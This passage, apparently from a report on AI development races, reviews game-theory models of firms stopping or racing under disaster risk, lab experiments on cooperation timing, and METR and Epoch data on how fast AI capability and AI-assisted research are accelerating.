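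Noise sets the lower limit. Cutting the period from a year to a month reduces both the profit from one period of cheating and the cheater's effect on the reading to a twelfth. The noise falls only to 29 per cent of its yearly size, because random movements cancel out less over a month than over a year. A cheater therefore shifts the monthly reading by only 0.29 standard deviations.

With evidence that weak, no alarm level deters cheating. If the firms set the alarm at one standard deviation, it goes off in 24 per cent of months with cheating but also in 16 per cent of months without. With monthly tests, honest firms would have only a 13 per cent chance of getting through a year without a false alarm, so a cheater would have little future cooperation to lose. If the firms set the alarm high enough to avoid these false alarms, it almost never goes off, even when someone cheats.

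Whether frequent decisions undermine restraint depends on whether the evidence builds up gradually through noise or arrives as distinct events. Suppose the alarm is a distinct event, such as a leak to the press, and leaks happen at a rate of 0.1 a year when both firms hold back and 0.5 a year when one races. For very short periods, the condition for restraint becomes 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 ≥ r, which does not depend on the length of the period. At r = 10 per cent, restraint then survives however often the firms decide. If racing raised the leak rate only to 0.25 a year, restraint would fail at the same r with any period.

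### Stopping for good

In "Racing to Ruin", Fudenberg and Koh study evidence that may arrive late but is never wrong. Two firms advance at a constant speed until they stop, and neither can restart after stopping. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology, falls with its rival's, and continues after the firm stops. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard depends on how far the leader has got and ends once both firms have stopped, whereas in the pacing game it continued until safety caught up.

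A firm that advances for another moment raises all its future profit by some percentage but risks losing all of it. If its rival has stopped, the firm therefore keeps advancing until the growth rate of its profit falls to the hazard rate, which is the probability of that loss per unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find two limits on how far the leader goes when each firm sees immediately whether the other has stopped.

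The upper limit on how far the race can go in any equilibrium is the point at which a firm tied with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and, as the only firm still advancing, will want to stop as well. Either firm can therefore end the race, and both gain if it ends. Backward induction supports restraint here, although it ruled out restraint in the race with a known last round.

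The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage a firm gains from its own progress, so a firm whose rival does advance has at least as much reason to continue.

In one example, the firms share a market in proportion to a score that rises with technology. Each unit of progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3, plus a gain from taking some of its rival's share, which adds 0.5 when the two are level. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The top row of the table shows the results of the same formulas for two firms that could bind themselves to stop together.

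| Case | Technology at the stop | Hazard at the stop | Chance that disaster has struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Rival never started (lower limit) | 1.91 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Level rivals (upper limit) | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78% |

Perfect observation thus ends the race, but possibly long after the point both firms would choose together. Firms bound to a joint decision stop earlier because they gain nothing jointly by taking market share from each other. Fudenberg and Koh also show that either both firms stop at the upper limit, or one stops earlier and the other continues for a while but also stops short of that limit.

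### Late news of a stop

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The news arrives at a constant rate ω, so the delay is exponentially distributed with mean 1/ω. When the news arrives, the firm learns that its rival has stopped, but not when. Until then, it cannot be sure whether the rival has stopped or is still racing. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the hazard.

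Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α = 0.5, its rival's lowers it at β = 0.25, the hazard is 1 and r = 0.1. The hazard exceeds α, so the upper limit is at the starting point, and with immediate observation both firms stop at once. Per unit of current profit, the possible outcomes are worth

- 10 if both stop immediately;
- 1.18 if both race forever;
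- 0.74 to a firm that stops while its rival never does.

If news travels too slowly, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, though there are still others in which the firms stop. The critical rate of news is rα/(λ − α + β), or 1/15 here, an average delay of 15 units of time. At that rate, news of a stop arrives before disaster in only one case out of 16. Stopping is still worth the risk because a joint stop is much better for both firms than a race. Less patient firms need faster news. At r = 0.5, the longest average delay that rules out endless racing falls from 15 to 3.

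When news travels faster than this, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping, but each would like the other to stop first. The firm that stops second gains technology and profit before the news arrives, so both may continue past the upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough news, the average overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay. A firm that outlasts its rival gains only the extra profit from one delay, while both firms lose a fixed share of their value for every moment they wait, so a long wait is not worthwhile when the delay is short.

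Their general bound is fairly loose. In the example, it applies only when the average delay is below about 0.05 units. At an average delay of 0.01, it allows an average overshoot of 0.18 units, which corresponds to a chance of disaster of up to 16 per cent.

### Doubts about the rival

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational or always races, and that its rival can't tell which. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. If a firm stops and its rival never does, the firm loses 0.44 (1.18 minus 0.74). It weighs this loss against the gain from stopping if the rival is rational.

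One way for rational firms to coordinate is to both stop at an agreed date, but each is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other stopped. If confirmation takes 2 units of time on average and the rival did stop, waiting for it is worth 5.45, compared with 10 for stopping on time. A firm will therefore keep the agreement only if the odds that its rival is rational are at least 0.44/4.55, equivalent to a probability of 8.7 per cent.

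Alternatively, one firm may stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears. If the rival is rational, this is worth 3.24, a gain of 2.07 over racing forever. The odds must then be at least 0.44/2.07, which is a trust of 17.4 per cent. These two thresholds divide trust into three zones:

- Below 8.7 per cent, both firms race until disaster strikes, in every equilibrium, even if both are in fact rational.
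- Between 8.7 and 17.4 per cent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria for rational firms.
- Above 17.4 per cent, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and the probability that two rational firms race forever falls with the square of the odds. At a trust of one third it is at most 18 per cent.

The thresholds are so low because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. They also depend on a discount rate below α − β, which is 0.25 here and is the minimum that Fudenberg and Koh assume for this part of their model, although every value above stays finite. At r = 0.5, which meets the assumption, the thresholds rise to 26 and 72 per cent.

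Faster news lowers the trust a firm needs to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. It also raises the trust firms need to keep an agreement to stop together, because they lose less by waiting for confirmation. The table shows two firms with a trust of 8.3 per cent, again at r = 0.1.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Outcome at 8.3% trust |
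|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping at once or racing forever |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% | Racing forever |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Racing forever |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

Shortening the delay from 4 to 2 removes the equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56. Even at a delay of 0.5, the guarantee is weak at this level of trust, because the theorem allows a probability of up to 90 per cent that two rational firms race forever. Slightly better monitoring of pauses could therefore do harm if firms trust each other very little. Firms with a trust of 20 per cent, however, would be above both thresholds at any delay between 0.5 and 1.5 units.

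This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that firms cannot resume after stopping, although most real pauses are reversible. If firms can resume, the upper limit no longer applies, and Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could sustain races beyond it, but could also support stopping earlier. The second assumption is that danger ends when development does. If a technology stays dangerous once it exists, stopping removes only the additional risk from going further, and level firms stop only when their profit growth falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. In the market-share example with r = 0.1, this ratio never exceeds 0.4, while level rivals gain 0.8 from progress, so the upper limit disappears. When danger persists in this way, a higher but constant background risk makes firms race for longer, because they have less future profit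 to protect.

### Knowing a rival's capability

Information about a rival's capability has different effects from information about its restraint. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the single-choice race of Armstrong and colleagues. Two states compete, and the one with the better performance (capability minus safety level) is more likely to win, especially in a more decisive race. A state with a performance lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 95 per cent at a decisiveness of 6.

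More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as the research path becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, and the United States was spending heavily to build a bomb quickly.

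As in the original race, knowing no capabilities is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own. Making both developers' capabilities public leads them to take fewer risks when their capabilities are far apart and more when they are close. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, with an enmity of 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.45 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a developer level with its rival chooses zero.

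Whether public or private information is safer depends on decisiveness, the degree to which performance rather than luck determines the winner. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer below a decisiveness of 6 and more dangerous above it. When luck plays a larger part, close rivals gain little from cutting corners and quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because most of them expect a wide gap between winner and loser. Above 6, public information may be only slightly more dangerous. With the same capability range and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent for both kinds of information when the better performer always wins.

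The historical evidence for these effects is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States could not check Soviet boasts and believed it was far behind. By 1961 it had built 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. They contrast this with South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which set off no race. They give only one example for each combination of information and gap between the rivals, so other explanations are easy to find. Building more missiles is also different from taking fewer precautions with a new technology.

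Each state in this model chooses only once, so information affects only its estimate of its chances. In the repeated race and in "Racing to Ruin", firms observe whether a rival is holding back or has stopped and can still respond, which can deter cheating.

A firm could infer whether its rival is racing or pacing by measuring the rival's capability repeatedly, but this takes time. Suppose a racing firm advances at speed 1, a pacing firm advances at speed 0.5, and each measurement of capability has a standard error of 0.1. The difference between two measurements then has a standard error of 0.14, so the firm must wait about 0.57 units of time before the difference between racing and pacing reaches two standard errors. In that time, a racing rival gains a lead of 0.28 over a pacing firm.

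Published test scores for released models mainly show rivals how large the capability gap between them is. In a decisive race between close competitors, this may lead them to take fewer precautions. If an inspector instead confirmed that a firm had halted a training run, without publishing what the model can do, rivals would know enough to respond to the firm's restraint but would learn much less about the gap.

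## Laboratory experiments on timing and racing

In theory, players who can respond to each other quickly may keep cooperating right up to a known deadline, as long as they ignore very small gains. Friedman and Oprea tested this with undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each game lasted exactly 60 seconds, then software randomly matched each student with a new partner.

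Earnings built up evenly over the minute. Two players who cooperated throughout earned 10 points each, with each point worth 5 cents. Friedman and Oprea varied the payoff for defecting alone (14 or 18 points, with nothing for the partner) and for defecting together (4 or 8 points each).

The experimenters also varied the timing. In the continuous version, players could switch at any moment and saw their partner's switches almost at once. In a second version, the one-minute game had eight rounds of 7.5 seconds, and players saw their partner's choice only at the end of each round. In a third, only the choice a player held at the end of the minute counted. The table gives the median share of the game in which both players cooperated, after twelve practice games.

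| Points for defecting alone | Points each if both defect | Continuous | Eight rounds | One round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Payoffs strongly affected cooperation in the eight-round games but had little effect in continuous time. Pairs varied widely around the medians, especially with eight rounds, where the largest group never cooperated but about a third of pairs cooperated at least three-quarters of the time.

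The software chose the starting positions at random, so most pairs did not begin with both players cooperating. In continuous time, 95 per cent of those pairs reached mutual cooperation, typically within three seconds. Cooperation then lasted until it collapsed in the final few seconds. If one player defected earlier, the other usually defected too about 0.6 seconds later, but this punishment was brief. When more than ten seconds remained, the first defector went back to cooperating in 82 per cent of cases, and most pairs resumed cooperation. The students were much more forgiving than the firms in models where a single breach leads to permanent racing.

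### Why faster responses helped

Friedman and Oprea's explanation rests on how little a patient player can lose. Let x be the payoff for defecting alone, y the payoff when both defect, and τ the time a player needs to respond, as a share of the whole game. A player who cooperates until its partner defects earns at most

(x + y − 10)τ

less than a player who timed its own defection perfectly. With x = 18 and y = 4, this comes to 12τ. In continuous time τ was about 0.01, so the most a student could lose by waiting was 0.12 points, or 0.6 cents. With eight rounds τ is 1/8, and the possible loss rises to 7.5 cents, out of the 50 cents that a full minute of cooperation pays.

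To turn this into a forecast, they assumed that each player picks a time to stop cooperating, and that these times are spread evenly over the range that pays at least as well as cooperating to the end. The median share of mutual cooperation is then

1 − √2 × xτ/(10 − y)

or zero if the result is negative. They worked this out after seeing the first results, so they ran new sessions to test it, with x = 18, y = 4 and between 2 and 60 rounds in the minute.

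| Rounds per minute | Response lag | Cooperation according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 seconds | 0% |
| 4 | 15 seconds | 0% |
| 8 | 7.5 seconds | 47% |
| 15 | 4 seconds | 72% |
| 30 | 2 seconds | 86% |
| 60 | 1 second | 93% |

The new results were close to these figures. Cooperation never took hold with two or four rounds. It then rose almost in a straight line as the lag shrank, and with 60 rounds it came close to the level in continuous time. The formula was less accurate for the easiest payoffs in the earlier eight-round games, where it gives 59 per cent and the students reached 75. Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that other approximate equilibria exist and lead to different predictions.

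Only the timing differed between these games, so we can be fairly confident that faster responses caused the extra cooperation. Students played the 60-round game almost as they played the continuous version, even though it had discrete rounds and a known last round. Cooperation depended mainly on the length of the response lag rather than on whether time was discrete or continuous.

These lags may not scale up to a race between AI developers. The explanation depends on players ignoring small gains, and a share of profit worth half a cent to a student could be worth millions of dollars to an AI developer. The students also won no prize for being ahead when the minute ended. If the lags did scale to a race lasting five years, one-quarter of the game would be 15 months, one-eighth would be seven and a half months, and one-sixtieth would be a month.

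### Fixed and random endings

Most real races have no announced end. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015), Bigoni, Casari and colleagues compared games that ended at a known time with games that could end at any moment. Their 240 participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, each played 23 games, always with a different partner. Each player earned 1 point per second when both cooperated and nothing when both defected. When only one defected, the defector earned 2 points per second and the partner lost 2.

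Players could change their choice every 0.16 seconds, which felt continuous. Some games lasted exactly 60 or 20 seconds. Others could end at random after every 0.16 seconds, with the odds set so that games would last about 60 or 20 seconds on average.

The games with a fixed length of 60 seconds replicated Friedman and Oprea's main result. From the thirteenth game on, the median cooperation rate was 91 per cent, within the original experiment's range of 81 to 93 per cent, even though the students, payoffs and matching procedure were different.

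For a discrete-time comparison, Bigoni and colleagues used an experiment that Dal Bó published in 2005. The last two rows of this table show his figures as given by Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2011) in a working paper also called *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*. All the rates are averages for individual players, so they count cooperation by a player whose partner defects.

| Average length | Chances to choose | Fixed end | Random end |
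|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | about 375 | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| 20 seconds | about 125 | 63.3% | 52.3% |
| 4 rounds | 4 | 24.8% | 35.2% |
| 2 rounds | 2 | 12.5% | 28.3% |

In Dal Bó's games, a random end produced more cooperation than a fixed one, as backward induction would suggest. In the 20-second games it produced less, and in the 60-second games it made no clear difference. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that lessons from discrete-time games can be misleading when players respond quickly.

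The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because the number of moves changes along with the treatment of time. Dal Bó's players had two to four chances to choose, while those of Bigoni and colleagues had more than a hundred. Bigoni and colleagues cite a discrete-time experiment by Normann and Wallace in which pairs played 22 rounds before the ending rules began to differ. In that experiment, the rules had no significant effect on cooperation. A discrete-time game of 125 rounds might well resemble the 20-second game, but none of these studies tested one.

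### Learning to wait

Bigoni and colleagues were surprised by the low cooperation in short games with a random end, which none of the theories they had considered implied. They attribute it to slower learning. In every version, players moved from defecting to conditional cooperation as they gained experience, but they did so more slowly when short games ended at random, because a player who cooperates in a game that stops after two seconds learns very little about whether cooperation is profitable.

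To check this, they ran another version with the same uneven game lengths as the random 20-second games, but told players each length in advance. The *Supplement to "Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time"* by Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) reports that, after allowing for differences between participants, cooperation was 7.0 percentage points higher than in the random games when players knew the uneven lengths, and 11.6 points higher when every game lasted exactly 20 seconds. Uncertainty about the end therefore seems to account for more of the gap than the uneven lengths do, although the split is imprecise with 48 players in each version.

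In continuous time, players learned to defect later as they gained experience. Under backward induction they should learn to defect earlier, and in discrete-time experiments with a known end they usually do, at least to some extent. In the working paper's figures for 60-second games with a known end, pairs that stopped cooperating did so 5.8 seconds before the end in the first eight games and 3.4 seconds in the last seven. In the 20-second games, the gap shrank from 3.0 to 2.0 seconds.

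Over all games, these defections came 4.4 seconds before the end of the long games and 2.4 seconds before the end of the short ones. Players took about 1.5 seconds on average to react in the long games, compared with 1.0 in the short ones, so in both cases cooperation broke down between two and three reaction times before the end. This fits Friedman and Oprea's account, in which slower responses lead to earlier defection.

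FORRT's *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2022 check by Loomas and colleagues. They reused the original data and code rather than running a new experiment, so their check confirms only the calculation. They obtained the same estimate, that cooperation was 17.8 percentage points lower in short random games than in long fixed ones.

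### An AI race with human players

The students in these experiments could punish a defector, but they had no positions in a race. Domingos and Han added race positions in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which uses the round-based race with Safe and Unsafe development described earlier. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service for finding paid participants, and 340 finished. Each played one race as a company against another participant.

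A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The company that had advanced furthest won 100 units, worth £2. This prize was large compared with the payoff for each round, which was only 1 unit per company when both were safe. Only the winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

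| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Equilibria if companies never change their conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | Both unsafe |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | Both safe or both unsafe |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | Both safe or both unsafe |

The last column uses the thresholds given earlier, about 0.52 and 0.92. The data only partly fit them. Participants behaved similarly in the two treatments between the thresholds and less safely in the one below. But at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, they still chose Safe more than a third of the time, even though unsafe conduct gives a higher payoff against either kind of rival.

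The 60 and 90 per cent treatments have the same equilibria but very different incentives. Under the expected payoffs given earlier, a company in the 60 per cent treatment does better to be safe only if it thinks its rival is at least 68 per cent likely to be safe. In the 90 per cent treatment, the threshold is 3 per cent. If participants had weighed the payoffs in this way, unsafe conduct should have fallen sharply from the 60 to the 90 per cent treatment, but it did not fall at all. Domingos and Han had registered this comparison in advance as their main test.

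Allowing companies to respond to each other makes the fit worse. Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's previous choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these strategies added, companies start with Unsafe and stay unsafe in every equilibrium at 10 and 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both companies to start with Safe and copy each other, so neither is ever unsafe.

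That last result depends heavily on the rule that losers face no setback, a protection few AI developers could count on. Against a rival that is always unsafe, a company that starts with Safe and then copies stays half a step behind. It loses the race and keeps about 16.6 units. If it had been unsafe from the start, it would have tied for the prize but kept only 6.8 units on average, because of the setback risk.

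Domingos and Han's evolutionary model reproduced the observed rates only when players often changed strategy at random and responded weakly to payoffs. People playing an unfamiliar game once may behave this way, but it means the data give little support to any particular equilibrium.

The difference between the treatment with a 10 per cent maximum risk and the others is also uncertain. Domingos and Han added that treatment after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69 per cent of its participants, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent treatment. The differences between treatments are no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

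### Responding to rivals and falling behind

The rival's previous choice predicted how often participants chose Unsafe, but participants' attitudes to risk, measured before the race by a choice between six lotteries, did not. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The ratio drops to 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

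The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is even weaker. Averaged over all situations, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe only after certain choices. The table combines coefficients from the most detailed analysis to show how the odds of choosing Unsafe change when a participant is one step further behind.

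| Choices in the previous round | Odds of Unsafe, one step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1.34 times as high |
| Own Safe, rival's Unsafe | 1.08 times as high |
| Own Unsafe, rival's Safe | 0.84 times as high |
| Both Unsafe | 0.81 times as high |

Only the first row is based on a coefficient that Domingos and Han test by itself. That coefficient is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each participant's first-round choice.

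The experiment cannot show whether position caused any of this, because participants' choices determined their positions. Unsafe development is faster, so people inclined to take risks tended to get ahead, which could hide a tendency for those who were behind to take more risks. Domingos and Han therefore describe the results as associations. Giving some companies a head start at random would separate the two effects.

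Even then, the setback rule would complicate the interpretation. Only winners and tied companies could suffer a setback, so a participant with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe for the higher payoff in each round without any risk. Laggards might therefore choose Unsafe for the extra payoff rather than because they fear losing.

Domingos and Han's participants also knew far more than a real developer would. They knew all the payoffs and the maximum risk, and after every round they saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk. Each player's risk threatened only their own earnings, unlike the shared disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game. None of these three experiments varies the speed of response in a race with a shared risk of disaster. A direct test would vary the response lag across pairs and let one player's unsafe choices eliminate both players' earnings.

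## Evidence from capability data and developers' conduct

Outside laboratory experiments, researchers have to infer the payoffs and the length of a round from what AI developers release, spend and disclose. Two widely used records of capability are METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

### How fast capability has grown

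METR gives AI systems about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. For each system, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a system can work by itself.

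In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated how quickly the longest time horizon doubles, using three different starting dates.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time falls from row to row, as it would if growth were faster than exponential, but part of the fall comes from a change of tasks. METR had just enlarged its task suite, and on the old suite the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the line between them steeper. METR also had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

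A researcher who helped develop the method, writing for METR (2026), believes many people overstate the precision of these figures. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Its ends are about two doublings apart, or six months of progress at the recent pace.

In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, or about a month of progress at the recent pace. The choice of tasks matters more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the whole suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes without METR's public tasks. The shape of the fitted curve matters too. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, METR's method would have given it a time horizon of 9 hours instead of 12, because the curve would have been steeper.

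Since May, METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which takes longer than 30 hours. This limitation affects the most capable models, where different growth laws would be easiest to tell apart.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterward, though Epoch considers the data from before 2023 highly uncertain. A later Epoch analysis starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then, the best score has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If each point represents a fixed percentage gain in some underlying capability, that capability has grown exponentially.

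### Fitting curves to a short series

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight growth curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola with a singularity. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, used it to predict the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. It ran these tests on its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score on mathematics tests, and a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML.

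On the first three measures, Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But several curves that keep accelerating predicted each measure almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

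A single straight line did best on WeirdML. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

METR fits an exponential curve to its data because that curve fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. The comparison excludes later models, where any further acceleration would appear.

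An example shows why the curves are so hard to tell apart. Suppose capability was growing at two doublings a year twelve months ago and is growing at four now, roughly the range in METR's table. The growth rate could have risen in several ways, and each implies different future growth.

| How the growth rate changes | Gain over the past year | Gain in the next 6 months | Next 9 months | Next 12 months |
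|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump six months ago, then constant | 8.0 times | 4.0 times | 8.0 times | 16 times |
| Rises by two doublings a year, every year | 8.0 times | 4.8 times | 12 times | 32 times |
| Doubles every year | 7.4 times | 5.2 times | 15 times | 55 times |
| Follows a power law with p = 1.36 | 6.8 times | 6.8 times | 47 times | singularity |

The first of the four paths is exponential again after its jump, the next two grow faster than exponentially but always stay finite, and the last reaches a singularity within a year. If all four start from the same level a year ago, they differ by at most 19 per cent up to the present, while METR's interval for a single model spans a factor of four. Six months from now, the fastest path is only 1.7 times as far above today's level as the slowest. The paths separate clearly only in the last few months before the singularity.

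Extrapolation can also fail quickly. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon of AI systems that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably already has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra can do nearly all the tasks in the suite. A single jump and faster continuous growth could explain this surprise equally well.

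These records also cannot show whether a modeller should treat time as discrete or continuous. Each data point is an AI model, so the data come in steps even if capability rises smoothly inside the companies. A process that moves in steps can also follow a smooth curve, as the fixed-step version of dA/dt = A² does after its first few generations. A researcher needs the generation time to choose between the two treatments, and capability scores don't include it.

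### From research returns to the growth exponent

A steady exponential trend does not even establish that p is 1. In Jones's equation, if research effort grows at a constant rate and β is positive, technology eventually grows at σ/β times that rate. With σ = 0.4 and β = 0.8, for example, capability doubles every two years if research effort doubles every year. But p is only 0.6 with these values, where p describes what happens once AI supplies the research labour and computing power stays fixed. Growing budgets could therefore produce the straight line on Epoch's index without strong feedback.

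The same equation offers another way to estimate p. Divide the growth rate of AI software by the growth rate of research effort, and the result is an estimate of σ/β. In these terms, Eth and Davidson concluded that the ratio, which they call r, is probably above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also uses r, but for the growth exponent itself, so a reader who compares the two numbers directly will go wrong. The conversion is

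p = 1 + β(σ/β − 1)

The ratio is above 1 exactly when p is above 1, but the ratio alone does not determine the value of p. A ratio of 1.2 gives p = 1.1 if β is 0.5, and p = 1.4 if β is 2. If capability initially grows at 100 per cent a year, the singularity comes after 10 years in the first case and 2.5 years in the second. With the illustrative values of Li and colleagues (σ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), the ratio and p are both about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1.

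The conversion also assumes that extra AI researchers are as useful as extra research effort was in the past. They might be less useful, because they need computing power for experiments as well as for their own thinking. Suppose that labour and experiments contribute equally, so that doubling labour alone raises output only half as much (in logarithms) as doubling both. With σ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, p then falls from 1.3 to 0.9, and the singularity disappears. But if better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, experiments increase along with labour and p returns to 1.3.

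Past data cannot easily settle this disagreement. If a company's research staff and computing power grew at similar rates, its record does not show what one would achieve without the other.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

A more direct approach is to measure the feedback while it happens. METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and on 5 November they published an assessment of how much the company's AI systems were accelerating its research. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March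 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the 1.9-fold speed-up is taken at face value, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Most of this came from AI systems assisting human researchers rather than working alone.

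Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. Those who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

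If both numbers were right, a twelvefold increase in effective labour would have made progress only 1.7 times as fast. That would give a low σ of 0.22, and p could exceed 1 only if β were below 0.22. If labour had really increased threefold, σ would be 0.49. METR's measurement of progress is therefore little help in estimating p unless someone can also measure the labour behind it.

In a power law with p above 1, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. If the rate has risen by a factor m over the past year, the singularity is 1/(m − 1) years away, whatever the value of p, so a doubled rate puts it one year away. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 puts it between three years and four months and six months away, if the whole rise took place in the past year. If the rate instead jumped to a new level and stayed there, there is no singularity.

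The choice between these readings depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz, who expects further acceleration, concedes that the released models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Only the unreleased models weaken that interpretation. Anthropic's earlier estimate of the speed-up was 1.7, and METR's estimate is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

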